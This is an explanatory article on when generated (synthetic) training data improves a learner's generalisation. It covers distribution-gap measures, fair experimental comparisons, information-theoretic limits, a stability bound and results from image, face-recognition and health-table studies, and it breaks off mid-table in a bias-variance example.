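# When generated training data improves generalisation, and when it does not

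## What is generated training data, and what counts as better generalisation?

Generated training data, also called synthetic data, are examples produced by a model or algorithm and used to train another model. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), an explainer from the Alan Turing Institute, contrasts them with real data, which come from real-world systems such as financial transactions and medical tests. The practice goes back at least to the Monte Carlo simulations of Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in the 1940s. Today the generator is often a neural network that has itself learned from examples, and people often use one because real examples are scarce, expensive or private. The generated examples help if they improve the trained model's generalisation, which is how well it does on data it has never trained on.

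### From source to test score

For example, Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They used 45,000 photographs for training, kept 5,000 for validation and left the official 10,000 for the final test. A generator, a model that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, trains on the 45,000 training photographs, called the source. It then produces 45,000 labelled images, the same number for each class. A learner (here an image classifier) trains on the real and generated images together. Kua and Song used the validation photographs to choose which saved version of the learner to keep. The result is that version's accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs.

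To test whether the generated images helped, we compare the result with a real-only baseline, which is the same learner trained on just the 45,000 real images. The mixing ratio, α, is the number of generated examples per real example, and here it is 1. Adding images from one of the generators raised a ConvNeXt-V2 learner's score from 82.52% to 86.90% but lowered a ResNet-18 learner's from 94.85% to 94.31%, so the same images can help one learner and hurt another.

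The generator in this example was trained only on data that the learner also had. Wang (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, calls this closed-set augmentation. An external generator has been trained wholly or partly on other data, which is then the source.

### How generators make samples and labels

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. It generates new images by decoding random numbers in a single pass, which is quick but tends to give blurry results. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns each random input into an image, trained against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to undo noise that a fixed procedure has added to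 real images, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a velocity field that carries noise to images. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far.

A learner that classifies also needs labels. Kua and Song's generators all take the class as an input, so an image requested as a cat is labelled "cat". In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of diagnostic class and viewing plane, and labelled each image with the class and plane of the GAN that made it. For text, in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, Brundage (2026) had a language model write clinical notes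 with placeholders for names, dates and clinics. A local program filled in the placeholders and recorded their positions, which gave exact labels for training a model to find identifying details.

A generated image may not match the requested label. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on photographs of simulated injuries and found that its output often failed to fit the trauma scenario. A model trained on such images learns from them as if they were correctly labelled.

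### Adding, replacing, or training on generated data alone

In the CIFAR-10 example, the generated images are added to the full set of real ones. Generated examples can also replace some of the real ones, keeping the training set the same size, or replace all of them. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit-default tables, offers both adding and swapping, because adding tests whether generated rows help and swapping tests whether they are as good as real rows at equal size. Many papers report the generated share of the total, *s*, instead of α. When all the real examples are kept, α = *s*/(1 − *s*), so a share of 50% means α = 1 and a share of 90% means α = 9.

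Replacing real data with generated data is a harder test than adding generated data to it. Brundage held the number of veterinary notes constant and cut the real share from 100% to 10%. The learner's F1 score, which combines how many identifiers it finds with how many of its finds are correct, fell from 0.847 to 0.817, and the proportion of documents with at least one missed identifier rose from 3.64% to 5.34%. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) compares the same classifiers trained on real images, generated images, and both, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The classifiers did worse when trained on 1.2 million generated images alone than on the real ones, but adding the generated images to the real ones improved every classifier.

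### Which held-out data

The target is the distribution of inputs on which someone will use the learner. Held-out data, the real examples kept out of all training, may come from the training distribution or from a different one. CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, so a gain there means that the learner has improved on photographs like those in the training set. Brundage's 3,750 test notes likewise come from the same part of the corpus as the training notes, so the results don't show how the learner would do at unfamiliar clinics. Checking a claim about a new hospital or country requires real data from that hospital or country.

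There are degrees between the two. Zhang and colleagues had 362 photographs of 211 subjects and kept all the pictures of any one subject on the same side of the split, so that a learner couldn't score well by recognising the person rather than the injury. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark for identifying molecules. Its official split keeps test molecules structurally distant from the training molecules, but several published models had excluded only exact matches with the test set from their extra training data. When Liu and colleagues trained models under that looser rule, accuracy was much higher on test molecules with close relatives in the training data. Results under both rules are called generalisation, though scores under the looser one partly reflect memorisation.

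### Overfitting, bias and variance

A learner overfits when it learns patterns in the training examples that do not hold in held-out data. If most of the ships in a small training set are under grey skies, a learner may treat a grey sky as evidence of a ship. It would then have low error on the training photographs but higher error on new ones.

Bias and variance describe two ways of being wrong. Imagine collecting the training set afresh many times and training the same learner on each version. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth; variance is how much the predictions scatter around their average. For squared error the pieces add up exactly:

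expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

Classification error has no equally simple formula, but the intuition carries over. An overfitting learner usually has high variance, since a different sample of ships would have taught it a different quirk. Extra examples can lower that variance. But if they differ systematically from the target, they also move the average prediction away from the truth, and adding more of the same does not correct this. A generator fitted to the small training set may also reproduce its grey skies, so the learner sees the same coincidence more often.

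### Three measures of the distribution gap

How much harm the samples can do depends partly on the distribution gap, the difference between the distribution of generated examples, *G*, and that of the target, *P*. Total variation distance is the strictest of the common measures:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)=\sup_A |P(A)-G(A)|.$$

Here *A* ranges over all events, such as "the image is a cat outdoors". The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Any classifier's error rates on real and generated data differ by at most this distance.

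Nobody can compute this gap directly for images. Kua and Song used the guarantee to estimate a lower bound on it, by taking the largest difference in error rate between test photographs and generated images across 36 classifiers. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was 0.77 for the VAE and 0.03 for a score-based diffusion model. The diffusion model's true gap could still be large, because other classifiers might show a bigger difference.

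Total variation also ignores how far apart two examples are, so an invisible change of shade can count as a complete mismatch. It does not distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones either. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, one class makes up 67% of the real data, so any added set with equal numbers per class has a total variation distance of more than 0.5 from the real distribution. Yet when Kua and Song added eight class-balanced, transformed copies per real image, a Swin-T learner's score rose from 77.34% to 79.78%.

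Wasserstein distance does take account of how far apart examples are. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks for the cheapest way of reshaping one into the other, where cost is the amount moved times the distance. Formally, one considers every coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (*X*, *Y*) in which *X* follows *P* and *Y* follows *G*, and takes the smallest average distance:

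$$W_p(P,G)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,[d(X,Y)^p]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces this construction to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. Its value depends on the choice of *d*, and pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Because the measure is an average, it can stay low when the generator omits a rare class, since little probability mass has to move. Estimating it in high dimensions takes many samples and a lot of computation.

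That cost is the reason for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), as *MIND* (2026) explains. FID passes real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and fits a Gaussian to each cloud of points. It then takes the squared Wasserstein distance (with *p* = 2) between the two Gaussians, which has a closed form in their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

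$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_P-\mu_G\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID compares only the mean and covariance of Inception features, and a lower score is better. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example of a Gaussian and a distribution confined to a cube that plainly differ but have an FID of zero. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows the same failure with images. Chen started from noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for real held-out photographs. The real photographs scored so badly because the sample was small, but larger samples do not always correct the ranking. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently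 put two distributions in the wrong order.

A worse defect of FID for augmentation is that it combines realism and diversity in one number, as *How good is my GAN?* (2018) pointed out. Noriega Cedeño's twelve generators had FIDs between 25 and 54, which the study's scale rates as good or better, but their coverage, the share of the real variety that their images represented, was always below 9%. FID also does not use labels. On CIFAR-10, Kua and Song compared generated images with transformed real photographs. The transformed photographs had an FID of 37.5, far worse than the 6.7 to 11.0 of the three better generators, but they were the only one of the five additions that improved ResNet-18 at α = 1.

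### What a fair comparison requires

None of these distances settles whether the samples help, so we have to measure the learner's accuracy, and the design of that comparison matters. Training length is easy to get wrong. People usually set it in epochs (full passes over the training set), and a larger set means more optimizer steps (updates of the learner's weights) per epoch. In the CIFAR-10 example, 100 epochs is about 35,000 steps on the real images and about 70,000 on the mixture, so the ConvNeXt-V2 learner that gained more than four points had also trained for about twice as many steps.

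Brundage measured how much this can matter by training the same learner in both ways. The table gives mean F1 over five random seeds.

| Generated share of notes | Training length set in epochs | Training length fixed at 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| 50% | 0.866 | 0.895 |
| 90% | 0.890 | 0.865 |

Training longer on the same 1,249 real notes raised the learner's score from 0.830 to 0.886, nearly as large a gain as the generated notes appeared to give when runs were matched by epochs. With training steps held equal, the half-and-half mixture scored 0.009 higher than real notes alone, less than the spread between seeds, and the 90% mixture scored lower. Even the size of the epoch-matched gain is uncertain, because a separate three-seed sweep in the same paper reached only 0.850 at the 90% share. Matching steps means the learner sees each real example less often in the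 mixture, but it removes the advantage of extra training steps.

The comparison should also include strong conventional augmentation. Flips and crops are the simplest form; RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotations and colour changes, at a set strength. Kua and Song added as many transformed real images as generated ones, so the number of training steps matched. ConvNeXt-V2 reached 85.77% with the transformed images, so about three quarters of its gain required no generator. ResNet-18 reached 95.11%, above both its real-only baseline and the generated mixture. Zhang and colleagues used AugMix, which blends several random transformations of an image, and included duplicated images as a control. Without augmentation, their model predicted only the most common class. Several generators could beat that baseline, but none consistently beat AugMix across the five injury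 tasks.

Comparisons need several random seeds because training results depend partly on chance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that with random forests, which combine many decision trees, changing only the seed reversed which method looked better 10.4% of the time. Results can also change after correcting for the number of comparisons. When Noriega Cedeño made this correction for tests of three learners under several mixtures, the average gains of a small convolutional network were no longer significant, while a larger model kept a gain of 1.02 percentage points with training steps matched. The generator also needs several seeds. Kua and Song trained each generator only once per training set, so their three seeds cannot show whether a generator happened to turn out well.

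Finally, the test set must consist of real data that neither the generator nor the learner has used. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) describes earlier work that augmented the data before splitting them, so that synthetic variants of training examples ended up in the test set and inflated the accuracy. Noriega Cedeño found 104 training scans that were exact copies of test scans and removed them. Test data can also leak through the generator. Liu and colleagues trained a generator of mass spectra, the measurements from which chemists identify molecules, and used its output to train a learner that ranks candidate molecules. The learner put the right molecule first 40.31% of the time when the generator had not used the test data, and 47.01% of the time when the generator had trained on the test data and also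 produced spectra for the test molecules, though the learner itself had never trained on a real test spectrum.

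## Can a generator trained on the same data add anything?

In closed-set augmentation, the generator is trained only on the learner's own training set, yet its samples sometimes help the learner a great deal. It is not obvious what they add, since the learner already has all the data the generator was trained on. Kua and Song trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, using 450 photographs from each of its hundred classes. Adding eight images from a score-based diffusion model for every real one raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2 from 41.92% to 66.41%. Images from the same generator slightly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, from 76.66% to 76.25%.

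### Why the samples contain no new information

Information theory gives the doubt a precise form. Let θ stand for whatever we want to know about the world, such as what ships look like, *D* for the training set and *S* for the generated samples. The generator computes *S* from *D* and some random numbers that have nothing to do with θ. Anyone who already has *D* therefore learns nothing more about θ from *S*. In symbols, with *I* for mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another),

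$$I(\theta;D,S)=I(\theta;D),\qquad I(\theta;S)\le I(\theta;D).$$

The second statement, the data-processing inequality, is that no computation on the data can increase the information they contain about the world. If the training set has no hydrofoils, the generator cannot learn from it what hydrofoils look like. Kua and Song accept this for their own experiments, where the generated images give the learner no information about the target beyond what is in the training set.

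The argument rules out a gain for a learner that already makes the best possible use of the data, which neural networks do not. Many different networks fit the same 45,000 photographs, and which one training produces depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the examples in each batch. Extra examples can steer training towards a better network without containing anything new. For example, a horizontally flipped photograph of a ship adds no information in the technical sense, but it discourages the network from relying on which way the ship faces. The person who chose the flip supplied the useful knowledge that ships look much the same in a mirror.

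A generator can bring in outside knowledge in the same way, because its designers choose an architecture and a training objective that amount to assumptions about what images are like. Kua and Song say their experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from these assumptions and how much from seeing the same data again in another form. The two are easier to separate in an example with only a few numbers.

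### A worked example

Suppose we want to estimate an unknown mean from 100 independent draws with variance 1. The sample mean has an expected squared error of 1/100 = 0.01. Now fit a normal distribution to the 100 draws, generate 100 more from it, and average all 200. The fitted distribution is centred on the sample mean, so the average of the generated draws is the sample mean plus a random error *e*, which has variance 0.01. The average of all 200 is the sample mean plus *e*/2, and its expected squared error is

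$$0.01+\tfrac14(0.01)=0.0125.$$

The generated draws repeat the error in the real ones and add noise. Generating more draws reduces the noise, but the squared error never drops below the original 0.01.

Now let each draw be a pair of independent numbers, both with variance 1, whose true means happen to be equal. The learner doesn't know that they are equal and averages each coordinate separately, so its squared error for each is still 0.01. The generator assumes equality, correctly, and centres both coordinates on the average of the two sample means. If the two sample means are off by *a* and *b*, the generator's centre is off by (*a* + *b*)/2, and pooling 100 generated pairs with the 100 real ones leaves the first coordinate off by

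$$\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{a+b}{2}+e\Big)=\tfrac34a+\tfrac14b+\tfrac12e.$$

The expected square of this is (9/16 + 1/16 + 1/4) × 0.01 = 0.00875, which is lower than with the real data alone. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which lets data about the second coordinate inform the estimate of the first. A learner that made the same assumption could average the two sample means itself and reduce the expected square to 0.005. Adding the generated pairs would then only add noise.

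A false assumption adds error in the same way. If the two true means differ by *c*, the pooled estimate is off by *c*/4 on average, which raises the squared error by *c*²/16. When the means are more than about 0.14 apart, the learner would do better without the generated pairs.

The assumptions are harder to name for images. Wang cut CIFAR-10 to 500 photographs, 1% of the training set, and trained a diffusion model on them. Some of the cats and dogs it generated were almost unrecognisable, but adding 2,500 of its images raised a ResNet-110 learner's accuracy from 33.17% to 44.58%. Wang suggests that even a poor generator picks up useful regularities, such as a horse's outline or the look of frog skin, which help the learner when real photographs are scarce.

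The images may also have acted as regularisation, discouraging the learner from fitting the quirks of its training set. A generator that has not memorised its photographs produces variants of them, and a learner trained on many variants gains less from memorising exact pixels. But the larger set also meant six times as many training steps, which may account for some of the eleven points.

### The stability bound

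Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, proved a theorem about the generalisation error of classifiers in general. They define this error as the difference between the learner's expected loss on the target and its average loss on the mixture it trained on. The usual bounds on this difference assume that every training example is drawn independently from the target. Generated examples violate this assumption because they come from *G* instead of *P* and because they depend on the real examples.

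The proof bounds two differences separately. Moving from the target to the mixture changes the expected loss by at most a multiple of the total variation distance between *P* and *G*. The real examples are independent of each other, and the generated examples are independent of each other given the real ones. This is enough to limit how much the training loss can differ from the expected loss on the mixture.

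A small generalisation error in this sense doesn't mean high accuracy, because a learner can shrink the gap between training and test loss by doing worse on its training data. In the one-number example, if the loss is squared distance from the estimated mean, the real draws alone give an expected training loss of 0.99 and an expected test loss of 1.01. With unlimited generated draws (and an unbiased estimate of the variance), the gap halves to 0.01, but only because the training loss rises to 1.00 while the test loss stays at 1.01.

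Kua and Song extended the theorem to a more useful quantity, the excess risk. This is the amount by which the learner's error rate on the target exceeds the lowest error rate that any classifier of its kind could reach. They apply the theorem once to the trained learner and once to that best classifier, so the distribution gap enters twice. For *n* real examples and α*n* generated ones, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

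$$\begin{aligned}\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;&\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)+\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{(1+\alpha)n}}\\&+\beta\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\sqrt{\Lambda}+\frac{\log n+\alpha\log(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\,\Lambda\right)\\&+\frac{\mathcal{T}\log n}{1+\alpha}\,\Lambda+\widehat{R},\end{aligned}$$

where Λ = log(1/δ).

The first term is the penalty for the distribution gap. Its weight is 0 without generated data, 1 at α = 1 and 1.78 at α = 8, and it approaches 2 as α grows.

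Generated data can help by reducing the next term, which shrinks as the mixture grows, whether the added examples are real or generated. Leaving out Λ, doubling a training set of 45,000 examples reduces the term from 0.0047 to 0.0033. Doubling a set of 500 real examples reduces it from 0.045 to 0.032, so small training sets have more to gain.

β measures the stability of the learner. Replace one training example, train again, and see how much the loss on any image changes; β is the largest change possible. A learner that hardly reacts to single examples has a small β and cannot overfit much. Nobody has a useful value of β for these networks. If all we know is that a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, the first β term alone comes to about 106 for 45,000 images at α = 1, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

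𝒯 measures how much the generated set depends on individual real examples. Replacing one real photograph and retraining the generator can change the probability distribution of the complete generated set. 𝒯 is the largest such change, measured in total variation distance. It is high for a generator that copies its training images and zero for one trained on unrelated data.

R̂ is the learner's error on the training mixture. It is zero if the learner classifies every training example correctly, which is harder when some generated images don't match their labels.

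Zheng and colleagues used their version to find when generated data make the bound shrink at a faster rate as the training set grows. This happens if the total variation distance shrinks faster than the larger of β log *n* and 1/√*n*, but not if it shrinks at that rate or slower. They worked the condition out for two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with a generator that estimates the means and variances directly. The generator does not meet the condition, although its task is about as easy as a generator's task can be. Adding as many generated points as real ones multiplies the bound by a factor of order log *n*.

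A generator trained on the same data can still bring an improvement by a constant factor, which matters when the training set is small, the data have many dimensions and the learner overfits badly. Their experiments with GANs are consistent with this. The generated images helped greatly when data were scarce and overfitting was severe, but made little difference or did some harm when added to standard augmentation, which they used to imitate a larger training set.

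### Why the gain has a ceiling, and why the bound cannot predict it

The gain from adding generated data is the error of the baseline trained only on real data minus the error after training on the mixture. Both classifiers are of the same kind, so the second cannot beat the best classifier of that kind. The gain is therefore at most the baseline's excess risk, which is the gap between its error and that best classifier's error. This bound follows from the definitions alone. ResNet-18 misclassifies 0.42% of MNIST's handwritten digits, so no generator can improve it by more than 0.42 percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2 misclassifies 58% of CIFAR-100 images, so its limit could be far higher, but nobody knows how much higher without knowing the best error rate such a network could reach.

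The rest of the bound implies that a larger distribution gap should hurt and that a small real training set should leave more room for generated data to help, but it does not show by how much. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the sample-size term falls by about 0.0014, while the distribution-gap term is at least 0.03 even for the generator with the smallest estimated gap. If we ignored constant factors and read the bound as a forecast, we would expect that generator to increase the error. It actually improved three of the four learners by about three to four points, which does not contradict the bound, because an upper bound can rise while the error itself falls.

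One of Wang's experiments shows how loose the bound can be. A ResNet-110 trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from a diffusion model's images was right more than 98% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*<sub>TV</sub>)/2. If 98% holds for new images, the total variation distance is at least 0.96, and at α = 5 the first term of the bound is at least 1.6, so the bound permits any error rate. Yet adding five of these images per photograph raised ResNet-110's accuracy on the ten classes from 93.42% to 96.42%. The differences that identified the generated images mattered little for classifying objects, and Wang found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier represents real and generated images in largely overlapping ways.

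### Six datasets, four generators and four learners

Kua and Song tested these directions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). They trained a VAE, two diffusion models (DDPM and the score-based one) and a flow-matching model from scratch on each dataset. The learners were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, and two transformers, ViT and Swin-T. All learners already used random crops and flips, except on MNIST. Mixing ratios ranged from 0.2 to 8, and the control with transformed real images was run at every ratio.

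The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two CIFAR datasets. "Generated" is the best result from a diffusion or flow-matching model at that ratio.

| Dataset and learner | Real only | Transformed, α = 1 | Generated, α = 1 | Generated, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52 | 85.77 | 86.90 | 91.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 85.44 | 87.60 | 89.09 | 93.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 87.67 | 89.73 | 90.56 | 93.41 |
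| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.85 | 95.11 | 94.51 | 94.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 46.55 | 51.43 | 66.41 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 58.66 | 61.41 | 64.47 | 72.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.69 | 61.29 | 63.07 | 73.09 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 76.85 | 75.93 | 77.11 |

The weakest learner gains most and the strongest gains almost nothing, as the ceiling on the gain suggests. But even with eight generated images per photograph, the other three learners still do worse than a ResNet-18 trained on the photographs alone. Someone with only CIFAR-10 would have done better to change the network than to train a generator.

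Conventional augmentation accounts for much of the improvement. At α = 1, the transformed photographs gave the three learners that improved between about half and three quarters of the best generator's gain. Kua and Song conclude that, across the grid, the transformed photographs achieve most of the largest gains at the same number of training steps. The runs at α = 8 also had nine times as many steps as the real-only baseline, so their gains partly reflect longer training.

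The VAE, whose images are blurry, barely changed the scores of the three weaker learners on either CIFAR dataset and lowered ResNet-18's score on CIFAR-100 by four points at α = 1. Generators with a larger estimated distribution gap generally helped less on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, this estimate predicted how much a generator helped better than FID did. The VAE had by far the worst FID, 20.9 compared with DDPM's 5.0, but its estimated gap was smaller, 0.03 compared with 0.13. ResNet-18 scored 99.64% with the VAE's digits and 99.25% with DDPM's. However, the gains and the gap estimates share some of the same test errors, so the relation between them may look stronger than it is.

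Gains and losses on the other datasets were mostly small. On BloodMNIST, flow matching took ConvNeXt-V2 from 96.97% to 98.19% at α = 8. On MNIST, where there was almost nothing to gain, eight DDPM digits per real one raised ResNet-18's error rate from 0.42% to 1.01%.

DermaMNIST does not fit the pattern. ResNet-18 was again the most accurate baseline, but it gained the most, rising from 78.35% to 82.83% with the score-based model at α = 8. With transformed images it reached 80.42%. The same generator lowered the accuracy of the other three learners. DDPM and the VAE had the same estimated gap of 0.40, but at α = 8 DDPM cut ViT's accuracy from 77.64% to 72.62%, while the VAE left it at 77.97%. Unlike the real images, the added ones were split equally among the classes, so Kua and Song cannot tell how much of these results comes from the changed class balance.

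They also repeated the experiment at α = 1 with less real data, retraining the generators each time. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 did improve, from 84.20% to 86.26%, though transformed images raised it to 87.25%. Generated data does not always help more when real data is scarce, because the generator also gets worse with less training data. On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 gained 9.5 points from the score-based model with the full training set but only 2.4 with a fifth of it, and the generator's estimated gap grew from 0.08 to 0.31.

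Earlier results were worse. Kua and Song recount that GAN samples lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *How good is my GAN?* and on ImageNet in 2019 work by Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals. Generators have improved since then, but the losses for ResNet-18 show that using a modern one does not guarantee better accuracy.

Wang's ResNet-110 is harder to reconcile with this. It gained three points on all of CIFAR-10 and ended above every score in the table, although its baseline of 93.42% was already strong. The two studies used different generators, learners and training schedules, and neither shows which of these differences matters. Wang's main runs also lack a control with the same number of transformed photographs, so we don't know how much of the gain longer training alone would have produced.

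### How many generated images equal one real image?

Wang also measured how many generated images it takes to match the benefit of extra real ones. The first step was to take part of a dataset as a starting set, add some of the held-back real images, and record the accuracy. Wang then trained a generator on the starting set alone and counted how many generated images had to be added to that set to reach the same accuracy. The figures below come from the measured accuracies. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

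| Starting set | Real images added | Generated images for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 | 25,000 | just over 50,000 |
| BloodMNIST, 1,200 | 1,200 | about 2,400 |
| BloodMNIST, 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| ImageNet-100, 6,500 | 3,250 | more than 65,000 |
| ImageNet-100, 26,000 | 13,000 | more than 130,000 |

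On small, simple pictures, a real image was worth roughly two generated ones for doubling the training set. Larger increases required more generated images per real one. Adding 10,000 real photographs to the initial 5,000 from CIFAR-10 gave 87.29% accuracy, while adding 25,000 generated images gave only 86.17%. On ImageNet-100, a real image was worth more than ten generated ones, and more than twenty with the smaller starting set.

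Wang attributes the falling returns to a lack of variety. In the features of a pretrained network, the spread among images of the same class measured 2.09 for real ImageNet-100 images and 1.17 for generated ones. After the first few thousand generated images, each new one mostly resembles images already in the training set.

The rates for CIFAR-10 and BloodMNIST somewhat overstate the value of generated images, because Wang fixed the number of epochs rather than training steps, so runs with more images also trained for more steps. Every run on the larger ImageNet-100 set used the same number of steps, so its poor rate is more trustworthy. Wang also fitted a formula to the results, but it overestimates the value of generated images when the starting set is large. For 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, it predicts that 0.8 generated images can replace one real image, but the measured figure is about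 two.

In a side experiment, ResNet-110 scored 85.00% on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation. Flips alone raised the score to 89.04%, crops alone to 89.90%, and one generated image per photograph to 90.53%. Flips and crops together raised it to 93.42%, with half as many images as the run that used generated ones.

### Inventing new people for face recognition

All of these generators are meant to imitate the training set, but two methods for face recognition use the generator to make something the training set doesn't contain. A face-recognition network is trained on photographs of thousands of people, with each person as a class, and is then used to judge whether two photographs show the same person. In *AugGen*, Rahimi, Teney and Marcel (2025) trained a diffusion model on 160,000 photographs of about 10,000 people, with the person's identity as an input. They then gave it a weighted sum of two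 identities, searching for weights at which the resulting faces looked like each other but unlike either original, and labelled each blend as a new person.

Their strictest test measures the share of matching pairs the network accepts when it may wrongly accept only one in a million non-matching pairs. On the IJB-C benchmark, adding 600,000 generated images raised this rate from 70.37% to 78.58%. Adding 110,000 real photographs instead gave 78.49%, so it took between five and six generated images to match the benefit of one real photograph. A larger network trained on the original photographs reached 72.56%. With 400,000 generated images the rate was already 78.48%, so the last 200,000 added only 0.1 percentage points. A training set of 800,000 real photographs gave 87.11%.

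*ScoreMix* (Rahimi and Marcel, 2026) replaced the search for weights with a simpler rule. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts how to clean up the image for person A and for person B, and the method averages the two predictions. The choice of pairs mattered. Training on real images alone gave an average of 63.82 over six benchmark measures. Adding 200,000 generated images raised the average to 64.92 when they blended the people whom the recognition network found most alike, 66.17 with random pairs from the earlier method, and 67.44 with the most dissimilar pairs. Rahimi and Marcel think that an imperfect generator cannot render the subtle differences between people who already look alike, so those blends don't challenge the learner.

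These gains are consistent with the data-processing argument because the researchers, not the training photographs, supplied the rule that a blend of two faces counts as a third person. That rule suits tasks where the learner must separate many similar classes, but it may suit other tasks less well. On ImageNet, where Rahimi and Marcel labelled each blend as partly one class and partly the other, a ResNet-50 went from a low baseline of 43.53% to 44.53%.

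### Would copies of the real data do as well?

If adding generated rows to a small table helps only because there are more rows, copies of the real rows should help just as much. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers compared generated rows with copies, using health records, and reached different conclusions.

Liu et al. (2025) drew samples of 20 to 50,000 records from 13 large health datasets, including hospital discharges and a birth registry. They added rows from four kinds of generator and trained boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The added rows helped most where the model did poorly without them and where some columns had many categories, and no generator was consistently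 best.

Liu et al. then tested seven datasets that were small to begin with. Relative gains in AUC ranged from 4% (0.71 to 0.75) to 43% (0.51 to 0.73). Generated rows also beat resampling, or redrawing real rows at random (p = 0.016), and were more diverse. Liu et al. therefore credit the rows' diversity and not just their number.

Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, cut the same 13 datasets to 50 or 350 records. They used seven generators, three of them pretrained language models. Their best learner was TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on many artificial tables. It reads a new dataset's labelled rows as context and predicts the outcome for new rows without updating its weights. With this learner, resampled real rows did about as well as rows from any generator. The generators showed signs of overfitting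 at these sizes. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from the larger sample size.

"Sample size" here can only mean the number of rows, since copying rows adds no new patients. Copies can still change what a learner does. A tree method that requires at least 20 rows in each final group can hardly split a table of 50 rows, but it can split the same table with every row repeated ten times. The copies effectively relax a minimum that was too strict for so little data, and lowering the minimum would have the same effect.

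The studies' results may differ because the learners do. TabPFN's pretraining already supplies assumptions about what tables are like, so a generator fitted to 50 records helps it less than it helps boosted trees. That would match the two-coordinate example, where the generated pairs helped only a learner that lacked the generator's assumption. Neither study tests this explanation directly. For small tables with a yes-or-no outcome, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues recommend TabPFN with resampled rows, which performs about as well as the generators and needs far less computation.

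## How much generated data is too much?

Generated examples can lower a learner's variance while adding bias, so the best number to add depends on how the two balance. We can work this out by estimating a mean again, this time with biased generated draws.

### The trade-off in one number

Suppose we have *n* real draws with variance σ² and *m* generated draws with the same variance, whose mean is off by *b*. The generated draws are now independent of the real ones, as they would be if the generator had trained on other data. If we average all the draws, the generated ones get a share *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the weight, so the result is off by that share of *b* on average. The expected squared error is

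$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

The bias term grows with *m* and the variance term shrinks. The table gives the error for 100 real draws and σ = 1.

| Generated draws | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 14 | 0.0088 | 0.0089 | 0.0094 |
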